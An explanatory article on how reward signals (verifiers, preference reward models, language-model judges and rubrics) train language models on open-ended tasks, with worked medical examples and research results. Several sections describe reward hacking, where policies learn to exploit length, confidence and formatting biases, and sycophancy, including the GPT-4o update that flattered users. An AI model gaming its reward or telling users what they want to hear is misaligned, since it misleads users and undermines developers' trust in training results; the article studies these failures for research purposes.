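# Reward signals for training AI models on open-ended tasks

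## Open-ended tasks and how a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known result or run a test on the code. Many requests to language models can't be checked this way. A medical explanation, a travel plan or a short story can be good in many ways, and the developer has to choose how to turn that quality into a number before training can start.

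The number is the reward. The model in training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. One sampled attempt at a prompt, including any tool calls along the way, is a rollout. "Open-ended" describes the answer that the prompt asks for. (Researchers also use the word for agents that invent their own goals, which is a separate subject.)

### One medical question, asked two ways

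*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and whose blood has become dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents per litre. The task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours.

An examiner could turn this into a closed task by asking only for the result of the usual formula, base deficit times body weight times 0.3. The answer is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, which a line of code can check. The reference answer to the open question works through the same formula but then recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the four hours, because correcting the whole deficit quickly could harm the patient. A response might give the safe dose without a reason, or explain the danger well but get the arithmetic wrong. Each deserves some credit, but it isn't obvious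 how much. A response that recommends giving the full 780 at once would pass the closed check, even though it is dangerous advice by the reference answer's reasoning.

Many wordings and levels of detail would be acceptable here, and a response can do well on safety but badly on clarity. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) states that open-ended tasks in general can have several valid outputs, each meeting only some aspects of the request.

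A task can require a free-text answer without being open-ended. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve language models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without the answer choices. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them. Each question still had one correct answer, but it could take many forms, so the researchers had another language model compare each response with the answer key. An independent expert reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49. That sample is small, and matching a response to a key is much easier than judging whether a treatment plan is sound without one. The drop in accuracy suggests that a reward for picking the right option doesn't test much of what a doctor would want from the model.

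### The training loop

Whatever produces the reward, the loop around it is much the same. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. One round runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample several rollouts of each prompt from the current policy.
3. Give each rollout a reward.
4. Convert the rewards into advantages. An advantage is how much better a rollout scored than expected.
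5. Adjust the policy so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and rollouts with negative advantages less so.

The next round samples from the adjusted policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per question from a model with 7 billion parameters and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to supply the rewards.

The update in step 5 has a compact form, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out:

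update direction = average of [ advantage × ∇ log π(response | prompt) ]

Here π is the policy, and the gradient ∇ log π is the change in the model's weights that would most increase the probability of that response. The formula multiplies this gradient by the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward enters only as a number, through the advantage, and the formula doesn't depend on how that number was produced. A developer can therefore replace a unit test with a language model's opinion without changing the rest of the training loop.

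To say that a rollout did better than expected, the algorithm needs an expectation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method still in wide use, trains a second network to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the policy. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each rollout with the others in its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Software that divides by n − 1 in the standard deviation gets smaller values, about ±0.39 and ±1.16.) In the basic form of GRPO, every token, or word piece, in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so training makes a good paragraph in a poor answer less likely, along with the rest of the answer.

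Subtracting the mean discards the absolute level of quality. If all four answers are bad, the two less bad ones still get positive advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same four advantages as the example above, although gaps of 0.01 may be only scoring noise. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

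The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias with right-or-wrong rewards. When the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails a prompt, the rewards have a small standard deviation, which produces large advantages. If eight of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1, but if only one is correct, it gets about 3.9. This may be useful when the lone success is real, but if it was scored correct by mistake, training reinforces that mistake more than any other rollout in the batch.

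PPO and GRPO also limit how much one batch can change the policy. They divide each token's new probability by its probability when the rollout was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the training objective.

### The penalty for drifting

Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still carry the policy a long way. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

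objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

*DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 10% and the policy now gives it 50%, ρ is 0.2 and the estimate is about 0.81. Multiplying by β, which was 0.04 for that model, gives a penalty of about 0.03 for the token.

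The usual purpose is to stop the policy from over-optimizing an imperfect reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, shows that this problem can arise even when a program checks the answers. In its experiments on school mathematics problems, a lower β let the policy drift further, and more drift typically came with a lower average score across a broad set of tests. In one comparison, however, the run that drifted most had the highest average.

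Some recent projects drop the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits it so that the policy can explore more freely. Whether that is wise depends on how much one trusts the reward, because the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved. It penalizes a move toward better answers as much as an equally large move toward answers that get high scores without being better.

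### Three places a reward can come from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from a verifier, a rule, program or small model that checks an answer against a known correct result or a test. *Tulu 3* named the method. Its verifiers gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that code can check. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over all tests barely changed (64.4 to 64.8). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds code, formal proofs, factual questions with a database to consult, and games to the list of suitable domains. For the bicarbonate question, a verifier could confirm the figure of 780 but could not judge the quality of the explanation.

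A reward model is a network trained on human or AI preferences to give a whole response a single score. It needs no reference answer when scoring, so it can grade a chat reply or a story. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on mathematics prompts with a verifier to training on chat prompts with a reward model, using the same optimizer and 5,000 prompts per run. A 4-billion-parameter model scored almost the same on a mathematics test after either run, at 79.8% with the verifier and 79.2% with the reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended replies, its score rose from 4.3 before training to 29.9 with the verifier and 61.2 with the reward model. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the larger gain also depended on prompts that leave room for answers to differ in quality.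 A language model graded the open-ended replies, so part of the 61.2 may reflect preferences it shares with the reward model.

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses. In the simplest setup in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the judge rates a response from 1 to 10, and the rating is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The developer can also give the judge a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for the prompt. If a prompted judge misses unsafe doses, for example, the developer can add a sentence to its instructions, whereas a reward model would need new preference data and another round of training. The grades still reflect the judge's own mistakes and preferences, which no one has documented.

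### What the policy can learn from a flawed score

A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for the quality its designers want. Yang and colleagues call the scores of both reward models and judges "proxies". A verifier's score is also a proxy when the check covers less than the designer cares about, as the figure of 780 does.

Training updates the policy using only the reward, not the quality the reward is meant to measure. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current algorithms treat this signal as fully reliable, and that even a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps contained about 20% incorrect labels. Random errors do limited harm because they push the policy in different directions and partly cancel over many prompts. Consistent errors are worse because the policy can learn them.

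Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the score of any medical answer that ends with a confident summary. Four rollouts are equally good and deserve 0.5 each, but two of them end with such a summary. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The 0.1 bonus alone therefore determines which answers the update reinforces. Over thousands of prompts, the policy will learn to write confident summaries everywhere, even when the evidence is uncertain.

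This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for fails to rise or even falls. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Scoring answers with a program only partly prevents it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that the one remaining failure under RLVR is an answer that passes the check without being correct, but that failure can take many forms. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training with program-checked rewards, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

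### How to compare reward signals

A natural first test of a judge is whether it agrees with experts. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, deliberately altered a copy of each, and counted how often a judge scored the approved one higher. This test has a clear right answer, but a planted flaw may be easier to spot than the difference between two unaltered answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares candidate judges with the majority vote of a reference panel, and counts false positives (credit for something the response lacks) separately from false negatives. The distinction matters in training because a policy can learn to produce the responses that earn undeserved credit.

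A reward signal must also separate similar answers. A judge may reliably tell a good answer from a terrible one and still give every rollout in a group 8 out of 10, in which case GRPO gets no training signal from their scores. Finer scores help only if they reflect real differences between answers, since normalization enlarges noise as readily as real differences. Separating similar answers tends to become more important during training, as obviously bad rollouts become rare.

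How well a reward signal resists exploitation is harder to measure in advance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures agreement on responses from an existing model, before any training against the judge. Its figures therefore don't cover the answers a policy moves toward during training, which are the ones that matter for reward hacking. The practical test is to train against the signal and have a separate evaluator, preferably a human expert, check whether quality rose along with the reward.

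Cost limits which grading method a developer can use. The medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues holds about 20,000 prompts. With 16 rollouts per prompt, one pass through the set requires about 320,000 gradings. A judge that checked each criterion separately would make about 2.4 million checks, since prompts have an average of 7.5 criteria. A reward model needs to produce only one score per rollout, but its developer must first collect a large number of preference comparisons. Doctors could grade the bicarbonate answers better than any of these systems, but no training budget would cover 320,000 gradings by doctors.

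## Reward models trained on human preferences and user reactions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the policy against its scores. Doctors could not grade 320,000 rollouts, for example, but they could compare a few thousand pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on their choices could score the rest. Annotators also don't have to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means, because they only compare responses.

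### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r. They then need a rule that connects r to the annotators' choices. Nearly all use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.8 gives 69%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the loss

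loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a bicarbonate answer that recommends the cautious dose and 0.4 to one that recommends the full 780. If the annotator picked the cautious answer, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator picked the other, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. The update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The gradient on each score has size 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so choices the model gave a lower probability change the scores more. If 69% of annotators prefer the cautious answer, the updates cancel out on average when the gap between the scores is about 0.8.

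Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, and GRPO removes the 5 when it subtracts the group mean.

The loss does not depend on why an annotator chose an answer. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the reward model gives the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The model learns the same bonus whether the annotators valued useful detail or skimmed both answers and took length as a sign of effort.

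### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when a policy is optimized too far against a reward model's score. Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They tried both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

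The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it erodes. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the score would peak at about 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gain would be gone by a divergence of about 55. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested how well it extrapolated to runs up to n = 60,000.

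Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early. It changed how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

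Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of quality on average, so average quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

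Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during optimization should reduce over-optimization. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows over-optimization, with diminishing returns.

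Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

### Whether newer reward models hold up better

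The 2022 experiment used GPT-3-era models and did not clearly show how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt. That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

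This growth is very slow. If the fitted curve held beyond the data, repeating the gain made by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well and gives a figure of 150 million, which is not much more practical. The theory behind the curve also implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels or train a policy, so their result concerns selection among existing responses.

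Improving the quality of preference labels has helped reward models more than adding more labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs and trained a series of open reward models on the 26 million that remained after curation. In an earlier version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best previous open reward model, which was roughly nine times larger. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points on average, compared with 3.2 points when annotators also had written guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools.

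Liu and colleagues also trained policies against older and newer reward models. The first two columns below give each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, an established benchmark of general preferences, and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which consists of pairs in which the worse answer is presented more impressively. The last two columns give the resulting policies' average scores on four sets of chat tasks.

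| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | 93.1 | 49.3 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork v0.2, 27B | 94.3 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, 4B | 93.4 | 67.9 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 96.4 | 86.5 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The older 8B model scored 93.1 on RewardBench, yet training against it made the Llama policy worse. The 4B V2 model scored almost the same on RewardBench and improved that policy by 5 points. The developers ran these tests themselves, and language models graded the chat tasks. The graders and reward models may favor the same kinds of answers, which would inflate the gains. The final scores also don't show how much further training could have gone before quality fell. Still, the results are good evidence that the newer reward models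 are more useful to train against, and that a high RewardBench score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful for training.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes work on reward models that write out their reasoning before they grade. These models did better than answer-only versions on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

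### Length, formatting and confidence

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that people often choose the longer of two answers, and reward models learn this preference. Gao and colleagues had already seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Reward models can learn a preference for formatting in a similar way. In the table above, the older 27B model scored the better answer higher in only 42% of the hard pairs, which is worse than chance, while the 8B V2 model did so in 86.5%.

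Long answers often contain more, so it is difficult to show that a reward model favors length itself. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) varied length while holding correctness fixed. For school mathematics problems, it compared a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model showed the expected bias toward length. It performed at chance with the short correct answers and much better with the padded ones, so it was mostly responding to length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long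 answers, and apparently overcorrected.

Reward scores also correlate with how confident an answer sounds, though this is less visible. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the more confident one higher. Training a policy on such scores can reward it for dropping caveats, which is undesirable in a medical assistant.

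### Corrections, and where the pressure goes next

Developers can correct for length in the evaluation, in the reward or inside the reward model. Length-controlled evaluation estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long. This makes comparisons of finished models fairer but doesn't change the training reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes correcting for five style features at scoring time, including the number of characters and paragraphs.

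Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations. They use the difference between the average activations for hedged and direct answers as a "hedging" direction, then remove that direction from each new answer's activations before the last layer computes the score. They do the same for length. The procedure reduced both biases without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the benchmark in the table. It did not work well for sycophancy, which seems to depend on how the answer relates to the user's beliefs and has no single direction to remove.

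The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for every token. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the 8B Skywork V2 model to score responses. The reward was the score minus λ times the number of tokens divided by 100. With λ at 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points and a 100-token answer loses 4, so the longer answer needs a raw score 8 points higher to earn the same reward. The penalty shortened responses, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open factual questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. With λ at zero, confidence and accuracy did not change during training, so the penalty caused the shift.

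This happened because length was only one of several features that raised the score. Once length was penalized, the policy could still gain by sounding sure. Ordinary tests would have missed the change because they measure the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses, while the policy moves to new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set, even for a tester who knows the true reward. None of the 30 published corrections they examined came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

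The experiment used only one small policy and one reward model, so it doesn't show that every length penalty has this side effect. But the DPO experiments described above are another reason for caution, because adding a length correction did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a mistaken belief or praising a weak plan. Annotators can introduce it unintentionally, and training can turn a slight preference for it into a strong tendency.

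Suppose that 55% of the time, annotators choosing between equally good answers prefer the one that agrees with the user. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. A policy trained to the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then normalizes. With β at 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by about 7.4. If the starting model agreed with a mistaken user 10% of the time, the trained one would do so 45% of the time, or 86% with β at 0.05. Real training runs rarely reach this optimum, but the calculation shows that a slight preference among annotators can produce a large increase in how often the model agrees with mistaken users.

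It is less certain how much of the sycophancy in deployed models arises this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the existing evidence as mostly observational. As a remedy, it proposes finding the policy closest to the trained one in KL divergence, among those that agree with users no more often than the model did before training.

### Thumbs, usage and the GPT-4o update

Users of a chat product also give feedback, and it costs the developer almost nothing. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, so it doesn't directly fit the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares two responses. A developer can instead train a model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up and use that as the reward. The feedback covers real requests, including many that no annotator would think of. But only some users click, and they react to how an answer feels at that moment, so they can miss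 errors that look right, such as a wrong drug dose.

Continued use is even harder to interpret, since people return to a product because it solved their problem or because it flattered them. In its account of its process, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures it checks when it tries a new model on a small group of users, but does not describe them as a training reward.

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

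OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

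OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this reward and the other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together may have made the model more sycophantic. The changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

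Adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary reward by 0.3 and raises its thumbs reward by 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the combined reward by 0.02, so training begins to reinforce it even though neither reward has changed. OpenAI did not disclose its actual weights.

The update also did well in offline evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead based on the user results. Those results were weak reassurance because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

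Isolating the effect of the thumbs reward would require training the same model with and without it, using the same memory and data, and comparing the sycophancy of the two versions. OpenAI's posts report no such comparison. They establish that an update containing this reward was sycophantic and that the company suspected the reward contributed, but not how much it contributed.

### What preference scores still do well

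A preference reward model needs no answer key, so it can score responses to any kind of prompt, and the developer doesn't have to state in advance what makes an answer good. Running the model also takes little compute. The strongest Skywork models have only 8 billion parameters and produce a score without writing any text.

A reward model can beat much larger systems on questions of taste. Liu and colleagues compared their best reward model with the combined verdicts of all the language models they had used for labelling. On a test of human preferences, the reward model agreed with people 79.8% of the time and the combined judges 75.7%. The judges did better on two tests of objective correctness, scoring 89.6% against the reward model's 87.2% on one and 87.8% against 83.4% on the other. A medical answer needs both kinds of assessment, because a developer can't tell from a single preference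 score whether the answer scored well for its sound dose or its reassuring tone.

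## Rubrics: grading an answer criterion by criterion

A rubric can have one criterion for the dose and another for the tone, so a developer can score them separately. Developers first used rubrics to test finished language models, then began to use the same scores as training rewards.

### From HealthBench to a training reward

The best-known rubric test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote for grading the model's next reply. A language model decides which criteria each reply meets. Many criteria are specific to one conversation. Others reflect a consensus among physicians about a type of situation, for example that a reply should state an emergency referral clearly and prominently.

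Training with rubrics requires one for every training prompt, not just for a set of benchmark questions, and the judge has to apply it to every rollout. Having clinicians write rubrics for 20,000 medical prompts would be slow and expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o draft them from the reference answers. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge without medical training could check it.

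*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes such rubrics from a "constitution", a fixed set of principles that applies to every prompt. A constitution can require safe medical advice, but only a rubric for the bicarbonate question can specify that about 150 milliequivalents over four hours is a safe dose for this patient.

### Adding up the verdicts

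Training needs one number per rollout, so the developer has to combine the verdicts. The usual method is a weighted sum:

reward = (sum of wᵢ × sᵢ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer fits criterion i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. Developers usually limit the result to the range from 0 to 1.

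Suppose a parent asks how to care for a five-year-old with a mild fever, and the rubric has four criteria:

- lists the signs that need urgent care (weight 1.0)
- gives a safe paracetamol dose for the child's weight (0.7)
- recommends fluids (0.3)
- recommends light clothing (0.3)

A short answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 1.7/2.3, or 0.74. A padded answer that meets all four criteria scores 1.0, even if it also suggests aspirin, because no criterion mentions aspirin. Doctors advise against aspirin for children with fevers because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. Training on these scores would reinforce the padded answer with the aspirin advice, even though it is worse than the short one.

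Adding the criterion "recommends aspirin" with a weight of −1.0 fixes this case. The padded answer drops to 1.3/2.3, or 0.57, and the short one stays at 0.74. But someone has to think of the error before training, or notice it during training.

Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase each fault positively ("avoids misinformation") and give points for meeting the criterion. With "does not recommend aspirin" at a weight of 1.0, the short answer scores 2.7/3.3, or 0.82, and the padded one 2.3/3.3, or 0.70. These scores are higher than the earlier ones only by a constant and a scale factor, which GRPO removes when it computes advantages. The choice of method matters only when penalties outweigh points, because the subtracting version then sets every negative total to zero and the policy can't learn to prefer a bad answer to a worse one.

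A rubric may also list only faults, which leaves the formula with no positive weights to divide by. In that case, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, starts the score at 1 and lowers it in proportion to the faults found.

GRPO's normalization also means that a criterion has no effect on the update when every rollout in a group meets it or none does, because it then adds the same amount to every reward. Even a heavily weighted criterion such as "lists the signs that need urgent care" stops mattering once the policy always meets it, and the lighter criteria then determine which rollouts training reinforces.

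### What partial credit adds, and what it hides

A pass-or-fail check can give only two rewards, while the four fever criteria allow 16 combinations of verdicts and 10 different rewards. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that having more possible rewards helps most early in training, when nearly every answer is flawed and would fail a strict check. Partial credit can still rank an answer that gets one thing right above one that gets nothing right.

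Combining verdicts can also reduce noise. If each verdict had an independent error of the same variance, the error variance of the weighted fever score would be about 32% of a single verdict's, or 25% with four equal weights. In practice, one judge usually gives all the verdicts, and its errors are probably related. A judge that too readily accepts a vague mention of fluids may also be too lenient about the dose.

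Individual verdicts are far from perfect. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on student answers to college chemistry questions that teaching assistants had graded against yes-or-no criteria. It agreed with the assistants on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older, smaller model that other researchers had trained for this task reached 86.8%. On a different set of questions about AI research, two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. They still ranked three research systems in the same order on average, so noisy verdicts may be good enough for comparing systems over many questions. But GRPO compares a handful of answers to one question, so errors are less likely to cancel out.

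A sum also doesn't show which criteria an answer met. In the fever example, an answer that only lists the urgent signs scores 1.0/2.3, the same as an answer that gives the dose and recommends fluids but contains no warning.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the fixed weights with a statistical model from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that an answer meets a criterion is

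P(met) = sigmoid(a × (q − b))

where q is the quality of the answer, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. A network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's text, and the reward is an estimate of q based on the verdicts. On hard criteria in medicine and science, this gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO.

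With this method, an answer can still make up for failing a major criterion by meeting several minor ones. In the standard model, if the judge checks the same criteria for every rollout, the estimate of q depends only on the sum of the a values of the criteria the answer met. So the method improves the weights but still relies on a weighted sum.

### What Rubrics as Rewards tested

Gunjal and colleagues gave every criterion one of four labels and turned the labels into weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared several rewards:

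- a rating from 1 to 10 with no further guidance
- a rating made with the reference answer in view
- a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", for every prompt
- a weighted sum over a rubric written for the prompt
- a single rating by a judge that has read the rubric written for the prompt

The last of these did best overall. In the final version of the paper, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report gains over the unguided rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so 31% on a score of 20 would be about 6 points.

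A smaller experiment gives absolute scores. It trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Unguided rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
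| Rating with a rubric that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |

Much of the gain came from giving the judge something specific to look for. Showing it a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer was only 0.3 points better than the reference answer alone, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better. The clinicians' rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones.

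The generic list performed worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to requirements and common errors that a generic list can't cover. For example, a fluent, concise answer to the bicarbonate question would satisfy many generic criteria even if it gave the wrong dose.

The weights seemed to matter much less. With the full rubric the policy scored 37.2%, and removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Differences this small are hard to interpret, since a run in the table above with apparently the same set-up as the full rubric scored 35.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfall criteria didn't help because the model writing the rubrics was bad at predicting which errors a policy would make, so negative criteria may still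 be useful.

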